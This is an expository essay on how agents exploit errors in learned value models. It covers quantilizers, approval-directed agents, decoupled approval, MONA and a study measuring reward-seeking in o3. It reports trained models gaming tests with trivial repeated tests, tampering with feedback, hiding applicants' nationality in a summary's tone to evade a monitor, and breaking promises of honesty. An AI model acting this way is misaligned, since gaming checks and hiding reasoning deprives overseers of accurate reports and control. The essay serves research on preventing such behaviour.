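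It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer into a trained agent. Sampling works when a system can draw many complete plans and rank them, but training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to an author's reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. The author instead proposes making AIs risk-averse by giving them diminishing returns from additional resources. Such an agent still maximizes, but it has less to gain from a dangerous gamble.

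The other difficulty is competition, which Christiano expected to push developers towards his unsafe benchmark. In the 2023 debate, the participant who used the face generator example quoted and rejected someone else's warning that an AI that doesn't search as hard as possible would lose a fair fight with one that does. This participant argued that unrestricted search wastes computation, because the agent also has to spend effort protecting its value model from its own search. The opponent did not think it obvious that agents designed to approximate unrestricted search would be less capable. Neither side offered measurements to support its position.

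In the earlier example with one trap in a million plans, an agent that picks the best of 100,000 has an expected value of −5.5, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets about 2.7. But the first agent avoids the trap about 90% of the time, and averages 4.4 when it does. A customer or investor comparing the two would therefore usually see the first agent do better.

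## Approval-directed agents

A quantilizer limits how selectively an agent chooses among plans, whereas an approval-directed agent chooses only its next action. Its overseer judges where that action is likely to lead. The agent takes whichever action a model of its overseer rates highest, and that model can be wrong. Supporters of the design claim that such an agent never optimizes hard against learned values, but any protection from the model's errors has to come from how few options the agent compares and how little it can do in a single action.

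### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano proposed the design in December 2014. In his essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur repeats one procedure:

1. List the actions available now.
2. For each action, predict the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length.
3. Take the action with the highest expected rating.
4. Observe what happens, and start again.

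Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself and can oversee many agents at once. In one version, Arthur predicts what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. This imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and far more time than a real decision allows.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions. If Arthur is playing chess and sees a winning move that Hugh would call a blunder, he doesn't play it. A goal-directed agent would, because its only goal is to win. If Arthur can predict Hugh's answers perfectly, he just does what Hugh would have told him to do.

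Christiano suggested several ways to raise this limit. Hugh could rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play Arthur examines, and these would determine the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions each second and the imagined Hugh thinks carefully about each, the system can play far better than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh judge, or become the overseer of a more capable successor. This idea grew into iterated amplification, in which developers scale up the overseer and the agent together.

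According to one reader of the essay, approval-direction is appealing because it may require a less intelligent overseer. The overseer of a goal-directed agent has to be extremely intelligent, because a slightly wrong goal may do harm much later. An overseer who judges single actions can notice and correct mistakes along the way, so she may need to be only slightly smarter than the agent, provided that it has no information hidden from her.

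### What a mistaken rating leads to

Suppose an approval-directed scheduling assistant greatly overestimates how highly its user would rate reminders, so it sends her too many. When she goes to turn reminders off, the assistant evaluates its next action separately. It correctly predicts that she would give any interference a low rating, so it does not stop her, and the harm is limited to an irritating afternoon.

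A goal-directed assistant might instead give a high value to futures that contain many reminders. It would then have a reason to hide the setting, and perhaps to conceal that it had done so. The value model contains the same kind of error in both cases, but the goal-directed assistant chooses every later step to bring about the futures it overvalues.

Christiano called this failing gracefully. In his example, an apathetic Hugh rates actions only superficially. The resulting agent works carelessly, and Hugh soon notices unless he has approved of actions that conceal the problem. Christiano also expected that an agent with a straightforward misunderstanding of what Hugh wants would do very little and would not be malicious.

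The argument relies on most other ratings being right. If the assistant's model also overrates hiding the setting, nothing in the procedure prevents it from doing so. And one action can be enough for a disaster, as another of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, then

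expected rating of driving = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

expected rating of waiting = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

and Arthur drives. Hugh's ratings are all correct, in the sense that he always prefers the better action, but they don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay. Christiano suggested that Hugh should rate unnecessary caution only slightly below the best action. If waiting at a sound bridge earns 0.999, Arthur waits. Hugh should also judge actions by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe.

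### Approval inside the agent

Predicting Hugh's ratings may take a lot of thinking, and that thinking could itself be goal-directed. For example, Arthur might run a calculation because it will improve his prediction. Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule internally, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. (The rule has to stop somewhere. Arthur can't ask whether Hugh would approve each time his processor moves a number, since asking also requires moving numbers.)

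Internal approval-direction was also meant to protect against Hugh's mistakes. Hugh may rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that maximizes his ratings might find and take such actions. An internally approval-directed agent would not look for them, because Hugh would disapprove of the search.

A reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors down one level. Hugh can misjudge a way of thinking as well as an action. But "look for actions that Hugh overrates" is much easier to recognize as bad than the individual actions it would find, so one correct rating of a thought could prevent many mistaken ratings of actions.

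This protection requires developers to control how the agent thinks. In 2014, Christiano doubted that they could get an approval-directed agent from black-box search, which tries many possible agents and keeps those that behave well in tests. He argued that data on what people approve of is scarce and that the search gives developers no control over the agent's internal workings. He also argued that an agent that earns approval in tests may not seek it elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize reproduction even though evolution selected them for it.

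In a note he added later, Christiano no longer agreed with this conclusion. He thought developers could probably build approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or gradient descent, and his priority was now either to handle that case or to understand exactly what stood in the way. The change matters because developers now make most capable systems by gradient descent. But nobody rates the internal steps of a network trained end to end to earn approval, so such a network needs some other protection against overrated actions. One participant in a discussion of the essay said that internal approval was not really relevant to AI built with existing methods.

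### How many options the agent compares

Suppose a model of Hugh's approval badly overrates one option in a million, and the agent takes an overrated option whenever it considers one. The more options the agent compares, the more likely it is to take an overrated one, as in the earlier example with one trap in a million plans.

| What the agent searches | Options compared | Chance of meeting an overrated one |
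|---|---|---|
| 10 actions at each of 10 steps | 100 | 0.01% |
| 10 actions at each of 10,000 steps | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 actions at each of 10 steps | 1 million | 63% |
| All ten-step plans, with 10 actions at each step | 10 billion | Almost 100% |

The agents in the top and bottom rows face the same ten decisions with the same ten actions available. The approval-directed agent will probably never encounter an error. The planner's options should include about 10,000 overrated plans, and because it picks the highest-scoring plan, it will tend to choose one of the most overrated.

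An approval-directed agent optimizes a learned value model, but only weakly. The second row shows that this advantage gradually disappears with long use. Over 10,000 steps, the agent has nearly a one in ten chance of taking an overrated action. If the action is reversible, the agent loses one step and carries on. If it isn't, the risk is like that of the quantilizer that makes 1,000 decisions.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same for actions as for plans and that errors are unrelated. Neither assumption is certain. To rate an action well, Hugh has to anticipate its consequences, so he may misjudge actions almost as often as plans. Small related errors can also add up over many decisions, like the small changes in drug dose described earlier.

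### Rich actions and smarter overseers

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents that maximize a grader's score, and he included approval-directed agents among the designs he thought people should abandon. He accepted that there are exponentially fewer possible actions than plans, and that misleading inputs should be a fairly mild problem when only a few actions are possible. But if an action can be something like three paragraphs of English, he expected that some actions would be seriously adversarial and that smart agents would find and exploit them.

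A three-paragraph text might have 300 words. With only two sensible choices for each word, an agent could write about 2 × 10^90 different texts, and an error rate of one in a million would leave about 2 × 10^84 of them overrated. No agent could read them all, so the danger depends on how the agent searches. An agent that compares ten drafts at each step is still in the top row of the table, and one that compares 100,000 is in the third. An agent trained by gradient descent to write highly rated texts may reach the errors much more directly.

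Rich actions also weaken the distinction between an action and a plan. "Run this program" and "send these instructions to the contractor" are single actions, but each can contain a plan with hundreds of steps. An agent that chooses among programs is searching over plans, even if it chooses only one program at a time. Many of today's AI agents write and run code, so this objection applies to them.

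Commenters on a republished copy of Christiano's essay had raised a version of the problem. One imagined an agent with unlimited computing power that shows a simulated Hugh every possible action, and argued that the agent would find one that brainwashes him into approving. Another replied that the agent would find a sequence of brainwashing steps only if it searched over sequences, and that the harm would come from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from carrying it out.

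Another reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process proposing actions, which iterated amplification is meant to ensure. A less capable proposer is unlikely to think of an action that fools a more capable judge. A follow-up comment conceded that even a dumb proposer will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches long enough.

Turner thought this defence would probably fail too. He was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader secure against an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident that they would not even if the grader was reasonably smarter. Experiments give these personal estimates some support. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker fooled a reward model about 40 times its size, and the Go program that beat KataGo loses to amateurs. In both cases, though, researchers had trained the weaker system specifically to exploit the stronger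 one. An agent that proposes ten ordinary actions at a time puts much less pressure on its overseer, so an overseer smarter than the agent may be sufficient when the search is short.

### Trusting the learned model of approval

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, described approval-direction as one of a series of fixes. An agent that maximizes its expected reward has a reason to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. Developers can remove this reason by having the agent judge plans with its current value model, which gives tampering a low score. But if the value model measures how much people like the results, the agent may still gain by manipulating people. An approval-directed agent therefore relies on people's current judgement of its plans. Hugh has not been brainwashed yet, so he gives the plan to brainwash him a low rating.

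Demski then asked how anyone could trust the learned model of Hugh's judgement, and how an approval-directed agent could compete with one that plans ahead.

The first question arises because Hugh can't do the rating himself. A rough calculation in a 2026 essay by a sceptic of iterated amplification shows why. A person considers several plans a second in daily life, or millions a year, so AI systems that did many years' worth of human work could need billions or trillions of judgements. An approval-directed agent would therefore still depend on a learned value model, which would do nearly all the rating.

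Christiano suggested that Hugh could guard against deep misunderstandings by approving of the action "consult Hugh". This works if Arthur is unsure, but not if his model confidently overrates some other action, because that action will score higher than consulting. Christiano also suggested that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to consult him even when Arthur knows what Hugh wants. That is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on Arthur noticing his own error, but it only covers decisions that Hugh or Arthur can recognize as high-stakes.

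On the second question, the 2026 essay gives the example of an AI inventing new nanotechnology. The AI may consider an experiment that its overseer doesn't understand at all, so a model of her current judgement can't usefully evaluate it.

The essay rejects iterated amplification as a way to build powerful AI but tries to salvage approval-direction from it, citing human pride as evidence that something similar can work. Someone who takes pride in her honesty may have learned it from a person she admires. She would love that person's approval, but she usually won't fake honesty to win it. While she is still considering the deception, she imagines him disapproving of it, and this stops her.

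The example makes it more plausible that a capable mind can work this way, but it doesn't show that the imagined judge is accurate. People often persuade themselves that their heroes would approve. One reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. The author acknowledges that people sometimes deceive those they admire, and does not claim to have a plan for building safe AI from the idea or to know whether it leads to one.

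### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind turned part of Christiano's idea into a training method. Their paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, addresses the case where an agent can interfere with the feedback it learns from.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives feedback on the action it takes. If the action also corrupts the feedback, training rewards the corruption. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and learns only from that answer.

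Suppose the agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which she rates 0. Tampering adds 10 points to whatever feedback arrives next. An ordinary agent receives 10 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it tampers half the time, it receives an average of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering. Working still scores one point higher, as in the overseer's ratings.

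Uesato and colleagues proved this for any corruption that adds the same amount whichever action the question is about. They acknowledged that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own ratings. In the example, if tampering adds 10 points only to questions about tampering, those questions get an average rating of 5, while questions about working get 1. Working is rated higher only while the agent tampers less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their method might still work if such actions were rare enough at each step.

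The method was tested in a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The approval ratings came from a network trained in a version of the task with secure rewards, and they included no penalty for tampering.

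| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, penalized by a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

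Much of the improvement came from approval alone, because an agent that optimizes only its current rating has no reason to seek out the blocks. The agent still tampered with blocks it happened to pass while collecting apples, and decoupling removed most of this tampering.

The tampering detector was a learned model, and it failed under optimization as other learned models have. It worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

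Decoupling protects only the route by which feedback reaches the agent. If the overseer overrates an action by honest mistake, training still reinforces that action. The experiments also assumed accurate approval. Uesato and colleagues expected real systems to use high-level actions, because people find them easier to judge, and warned that one such action could start a long sequence of steps that tampers with the feedback.

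### Training one step at a time

Five years later, a larger team at Google DeepMind applied the approach to language models in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The paper studies reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if she understood it. It addresses hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect unearned reward later.

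Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Developers can split each attempt at a task into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and otherwise train as usual.

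A step that sets up a later hack gets no reward from the hack, so it becomes more common only if the overseer thinks the step is good in itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that the agent has no incentive to control anything that happens after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for that step, for example by making a bad action look good to the person rating it.

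### Three environments

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, solved short programming problems by writing ten test cases and then a program. Its reward for the program depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

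After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary model earned the higher reward during training, but the MONA model did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

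In the second environment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

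The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant, whose loan should always be accepted, more favourably than an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its reward fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

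The monitor had little effect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to hide reasoning in ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused this.

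The third environment was a small grid in which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. It earns a point for each box, but the designer wants only one pushed in. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers could add noise to the approval, which came from a policy that already did the task correctly. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, at some horizon it did well without cheating. MONA also removed the behaviour from an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

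Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never colluded consistently, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

### Where the approval comes from

The programming result depended partly on the rater's preferences. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why the MONA model did not write trivial tests, since these can be correct. Lindner thought that the rating model probably scored thorough tests higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had rated only correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as good ones, and MONA would not have favoured either. He argued that this was realistic, because a human rater would also find ten identical tests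 odd without knowing what the model was planning. Filan remained sceptical that the method works in general.

The basis for the overseer's approval also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary the reward that a frozen copy of the model would earn by deciding from it. The hidden signals came back, even though this setup looks safer than ordinary training because the agent no longer cooperates with its own later steps. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable decision.

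The MONA paper ranks ways of producing approval by how much each depends on real outcomes. One of the safest is to approve only of steps that would help the overseer finish the task herself. The main experiments used a looser rule, in which the rater predicts how useful a step will be without seeing how the agent continues. An overseer could also delegate the prediction, for example to a prediction market, but traders might notice an applicant's nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward and bid the price up. The overseer would then unknowingly approve of the cheating. At the other extreme, basing approval on the full real outcome makes MONA identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

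The overseer's predictions can also be wrong. In the interview, Filan raised an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and its overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. If she imagines a bestseller and doesn't realize that it would be propaganda, she approves of the paragraph. The agent is then rewarded for the first step of a bad plan because it misled her about the result. Lindner had acknowledged earlier that a very capable AI might find ways to make a bad strategy look good. He answered that training doesn't push towards such a strategy unless the overseer rates it above the honest alternatives, and that the strategies an AI finds by default will probably look worse to her.

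MONA therefore does not solve the problem of a value model that overrates a single action. In some runs, the programming model still cheated in one step by writing a program that listed the expected answer for each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and fix, and advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

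### The cost in performance

MONA almost always gets less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, since it doesn't optimize total reward. This was an advantage in the programming and loan tasks, where ordinary reinforcement learning got its extra reward by cheating. Where the reward is accurate, though, less reward means worse performance. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA, which shares the limit Christiano described, would have great difficulty learning such a move because the overseer would not have approved of it.

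However, the limit is higher than the overseer's own ability to do the task. If the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would earn from that point on, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it chooses the best-rated action at every step, which the expert may not do. A policy that only imitates the expert can at best match the expert's performance. With a perfect estimate of future reward, MONA would find the best possible policy, but an overseer who could provide that estimate would have little need for the agent's help in planning.

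Developers can also compromise by letting the agent optimize over a few steps and adding approval at the end. In the grid, a longer horizon usually improved performance and made cheating more likely. The effect need not be gradual. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead. For similar reasons, they cannot prove that short-sighted training excludes multi-step hacks. An agent might stumble on the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, or pursue a hack because of dispositions it acquired before this training.

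They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating. They expect it to become useful when overseers can no longer tell whether an unfamiliar strategy is brilliant or harmful, which is also when giving up the brilliant strategies sacrifices the most value.

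## Whether an agent must seek high scores from its own value model

The remedies so far assume that an agent will search for high scores, and they try to make that search safe. In a series of essays in late 2022, Turner argued that developers don't have to build agents that seek high scores, and shouldn't. If he is right, they can avoid much of the robustness problem by building an agent that wants good outcomes and doesn't care how its value model rates them.

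### The two children

Turner calls the design he rejects grader-optimization. One part of the AI, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, scores them. The actor's main or only aim is to find the plan with the highest score. The grader can be hypothetical, so a plan's score could be the rating Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while. The actor can't tamper with this hypothetical Einstein, but it can look for a plan that would fool him.

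An agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using his sense of fun as a grader. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

Turner's main illustration is a mother who can give a new motive to her son, who has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (Turner calls this boy "evaluation-child"), or make him care about working hard and behaving well ("value-child").

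At first both boys study. Evaluation-child chooses plans using a model of his mother's judgement. Her judgement is flawed because she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve him. So the boy works a little less and spends more time near the gym teacher. When he is far more intelligent, he discovers that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, which makes this the best plan he knows. Value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they involve no hard work.

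Evaluation-child will keep working hard as he gets smarter only if hard work gets the highest rating of all the plans he can imagine. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not achieve this when the actor is as intelligent as the grader.

He also appealed to a principle from earlier writing on alignment, that developers should not build a system whose parts work against each other. In grader-optimization, the actor searches for plans that the grader will overrate, and the grader has to detect them. Even when the grader succeeds, the system has wasted computation on finding and rejecting those plans.

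Turner also argued that a simple goal doesn't seem to make a grader easier to secure against a superintelligent actor that can search a huge space of real-world plans. A grader for planting flowers looks about as hard to secure as one for human values. For example, developers might give a group of people 5,000 years to judge how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some plans would probably impair the judges' thinking and make them write down a huge number. Turner concluded that the difficulty comes from the design, not from the complexity of what people value.

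A reader pointed out that a grader can't be fooled if it gives 1 to a single, exactly specified plan and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this exception and narrowed his claim. Nobody knows how to build an agent that searches all plans and picks one that does what its designers wanted but that they could not have specified.

### Values without a score

Turner's alternative depends on his view of what a value is. He thinks a person who values candy has thousands of small learned habits, such as planning to get some when she is hungry and knows where to find it. He calls a cluster of these habits a shard. If she lost one habit, she would still value candy. The habits influence her decisions, but they don't add up to a single number that she could maximize, so there may be no plan that scores highest by her values.

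On this view, a value can be imperfect without being dangerous. Two students who differ slightly in how much they care about grades and learning will study differently, but both will probably do well at school. An agent that can think about its own thinking would also have a reason to avoid its blind spots. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that looking for plans that fool its own judgement will produce few diamonds, so it won't look for them.

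### A score in training and a score as a goal

None of this rules out using a grader to train an agent. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, but the trained agent may never think about the reward. People, for example, come to care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Turner objects to a finished agent that tries to get a high score.

The five premises of the robustness argument fare differently in the two cases.

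| Premise | The score only shapes the policy in training | The finished agent pursues the score |
|---|---|---|
| The value model errs on unfamiliar inputs | Holds | Holds |
| Some errors are large overestimates | Holds | Holds |
| The agent can reach them | Matters only for what the policy does during training | Matters for anything the agent can ever bring about |
| The search favours them | Training reinforces errors the policy happens to hit, and stops when training stops | The agent looks for errors, and gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable |
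| The result is harmful | Depends on what the policy learned from the errors | Depends on what the agent has to do to reach the errors |

A score used only in training therefore has to meet a much weaker standard, close to the one Greenblatt defended for RLHF with fresh feedback, but it still has to meet one. The robot trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often because training had reinforced a mistake that persisted afterward. This explanation doesn't require the robot to have wanted a high score.

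The two cases stay separate only if training doesn't turn the policy into something that pursues the score. A participant in one discussion wrote a short story, which Turner approved, about how an agent might avoid this. The agent is rewarded for human approval, which early in training it happens to earn through honest habits. Later it realizes that tricking people would also earn reward. Because it already cares about honesty, it keeps well away from tricks, so training never reinforces them.

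The story's author had doubts about it, because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce trying new things in case they are good, and an agent with that habit may eventually try manipulation. Turner replied that the habit could become more selective. He is curious about mathematics and art, for instance, but not about a life of crime, which would change his values in a way he doesn't want.

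### The case for keeping the grader

In the comments, Shah agreed that the argument is important for an AI that searches a large space of plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted value, but he rejected the conclusion that developers should abandon such designs. He argued that any AI useful enough to matter will act on strongly selected plans. The selection depends, directly or indirectly, on information about what people want, and the process that uses this information can go slightly wrong in any design.

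He asked why the mother would get value-child and not "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers who want an agent to value diamonds may accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and it may come to value pictures. Or they may reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it may later fill the universe with clear quartz. In these cases the agent competently pursues the wrong thing, without anyone having fooled a grader.

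Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, as the candy example suggests. Shah agreed that losing one small habit does little harm, but he worried about a value aimed at the wrong target, because by Turner's own account values direct the agent's optimization.

Turner and Shah also disagreed about what counts as a grader-optimizer. Turner published a rough program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes, adopts a change if its model predicts more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. This looked to Shah like an ordinary search for the plan that a diamond-predicting module scores highest, so he asked why it wasn't grader-optimization.

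Turner replied that the difference lies partly in where the plans come from. An agent trained to produce diamonds will have learned to generate plans about diamonds. An agent trained to get high numbers from a diamond-grader will have learned tricks for that grader, and may well consider studying how it works. He acknowledged that he was still "somewhat confused" about the exact distinction and could convey it better through examples. Shah accepted that the two agents would generate different plans. But that difference comes from their training histories, and Turner's essays compared finished agents without saying how developers would produce the right history.

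Shah was not persuaded by the toaster argument either. Suppose an AI that values diamonds can save energy by allowing some impurities, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. With a fleet of factories, even a 0.001% saving is worth a great deal, so the AI will keep testing the limits of its concept of a diamond. This could also be described as searching for errors in the concept, which the AI then has to spend effort defending. The same happens on a larger scale when people try to instil accurate values in an AI, which then acts on whatever inaccuracies remain.

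He also thought Turner underestimated what a good grader could do. Besides a finished plan, such as an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, it could evaluate the reasoning behind the plan and even the agent's whole training history. It could reject any plan that made the agent much smarter without also improving the grader. It would only have to be good enough that this particular agent couldn't exploit its errors.

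Turner summed up the disagreement by guessing how hard each of them thought the different steps were.

| Step | Turner | Shah, in Turner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent that pursues a grader's score | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Make the highest scores go to good plans | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent that acts on values of its own | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Make those values lead to good outcomes | Hard | Hard |

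Shah did not think this resolved much, since he still lacked a definition he could use to determine which agents were grader-optimizers. Neither of them had measurements.

I think Shah's replies defeat the strongest reading of Turner's case, on which the choice of design removes the problem.

A weaker claim still holds. A grader used in training has to withstand a policy that is still learning, which is less demanding than withstanding every plan ever considered by a finished agent seeking high scores from its grader. This advantage may shrink if the agent keeps learning after deployment. Shah compared such continued learning to giving people the power to edit their own brains, and he expected several of them to destroy themselves through careless use.

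### How value-child can still be fooled

One commenter imagined value-child reading popular neuroscience, deciding that surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. The boy dies because his model of the world badly overrated the plan. Turner conceded that value-child can make the same kind of mistake as evaluation-child, but claimed that value-child doesn't seek out such errors.

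Turner also accepted that other people can deceive value-child. He expected the boy to be fooled if someone who wanted him to work less controlled everything he saw. An agent can also mislead itself by using one of its values to justify what another favors. For example, someone who wants a golden laptop may tell himself that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people, which appeals to his altruism. Turner thought that sufficiently intelligent agents would resolve such conflicts between their values, but he gave no evidence for this.

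Value-child's values therefore still need some robustness against outsiders, like the robustness that protects a self-driving car from someone who puts stickers on road signs. They don't need to withstand his own full intelligence, unless he considers so many plans that he finds errors in them by accident.

### Evidence from trained models

In 2022 Turner predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce agents that primarily value their reward. In a later essay he stood by the prediction, but with less confidence. One of his original arguments was that an agent can't learn to seek reward early in training because it has no concept of reward yet. He dropped that argument because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. He also worried that this text includes many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and that models may imitate those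 AIs.

Turner distinguished finding an unintended solution to a task, as when a model writes the expected test answers into its program, from seeking the reward itself, as when a model overwrites its own reward function. People often call both reward hacking. The first is common. As evidence that the second is rare, he cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards altering its reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledged that there was no reliable test for subtler kinds of reward-seeking, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

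Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed such a test at Apollo Research and OpenAI, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often treat this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognized the set-up and submitted the code that users would prefer. So they trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards. The documents never described how AI models behave, since a model might have copied the behavior described.

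Their first version failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that EU law required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. In the final version, the documents always set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature and users don't, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

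gap = logit(rate of the feature when only the grader wants it) − logit(rate when only users want it)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

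They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest but can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
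|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the rate before the model had read any of the documents, so the documents about task completion did not make the late version dishonest. The 9% is more revealing because it suggests that the model would usually keep its word if it thought the grader wanted it to.

On 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader on neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, also rose during training. The gap changed little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the late version had not just become more responsive to documents in general. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift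 towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 versions studied are not the model that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the researchers make no claim about settings they didn't test. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, so the study doesn't show a model seeking high scores from a learned model of human values. But a model that has learned to consider what its grader rewards could probably do the same with a reward model.

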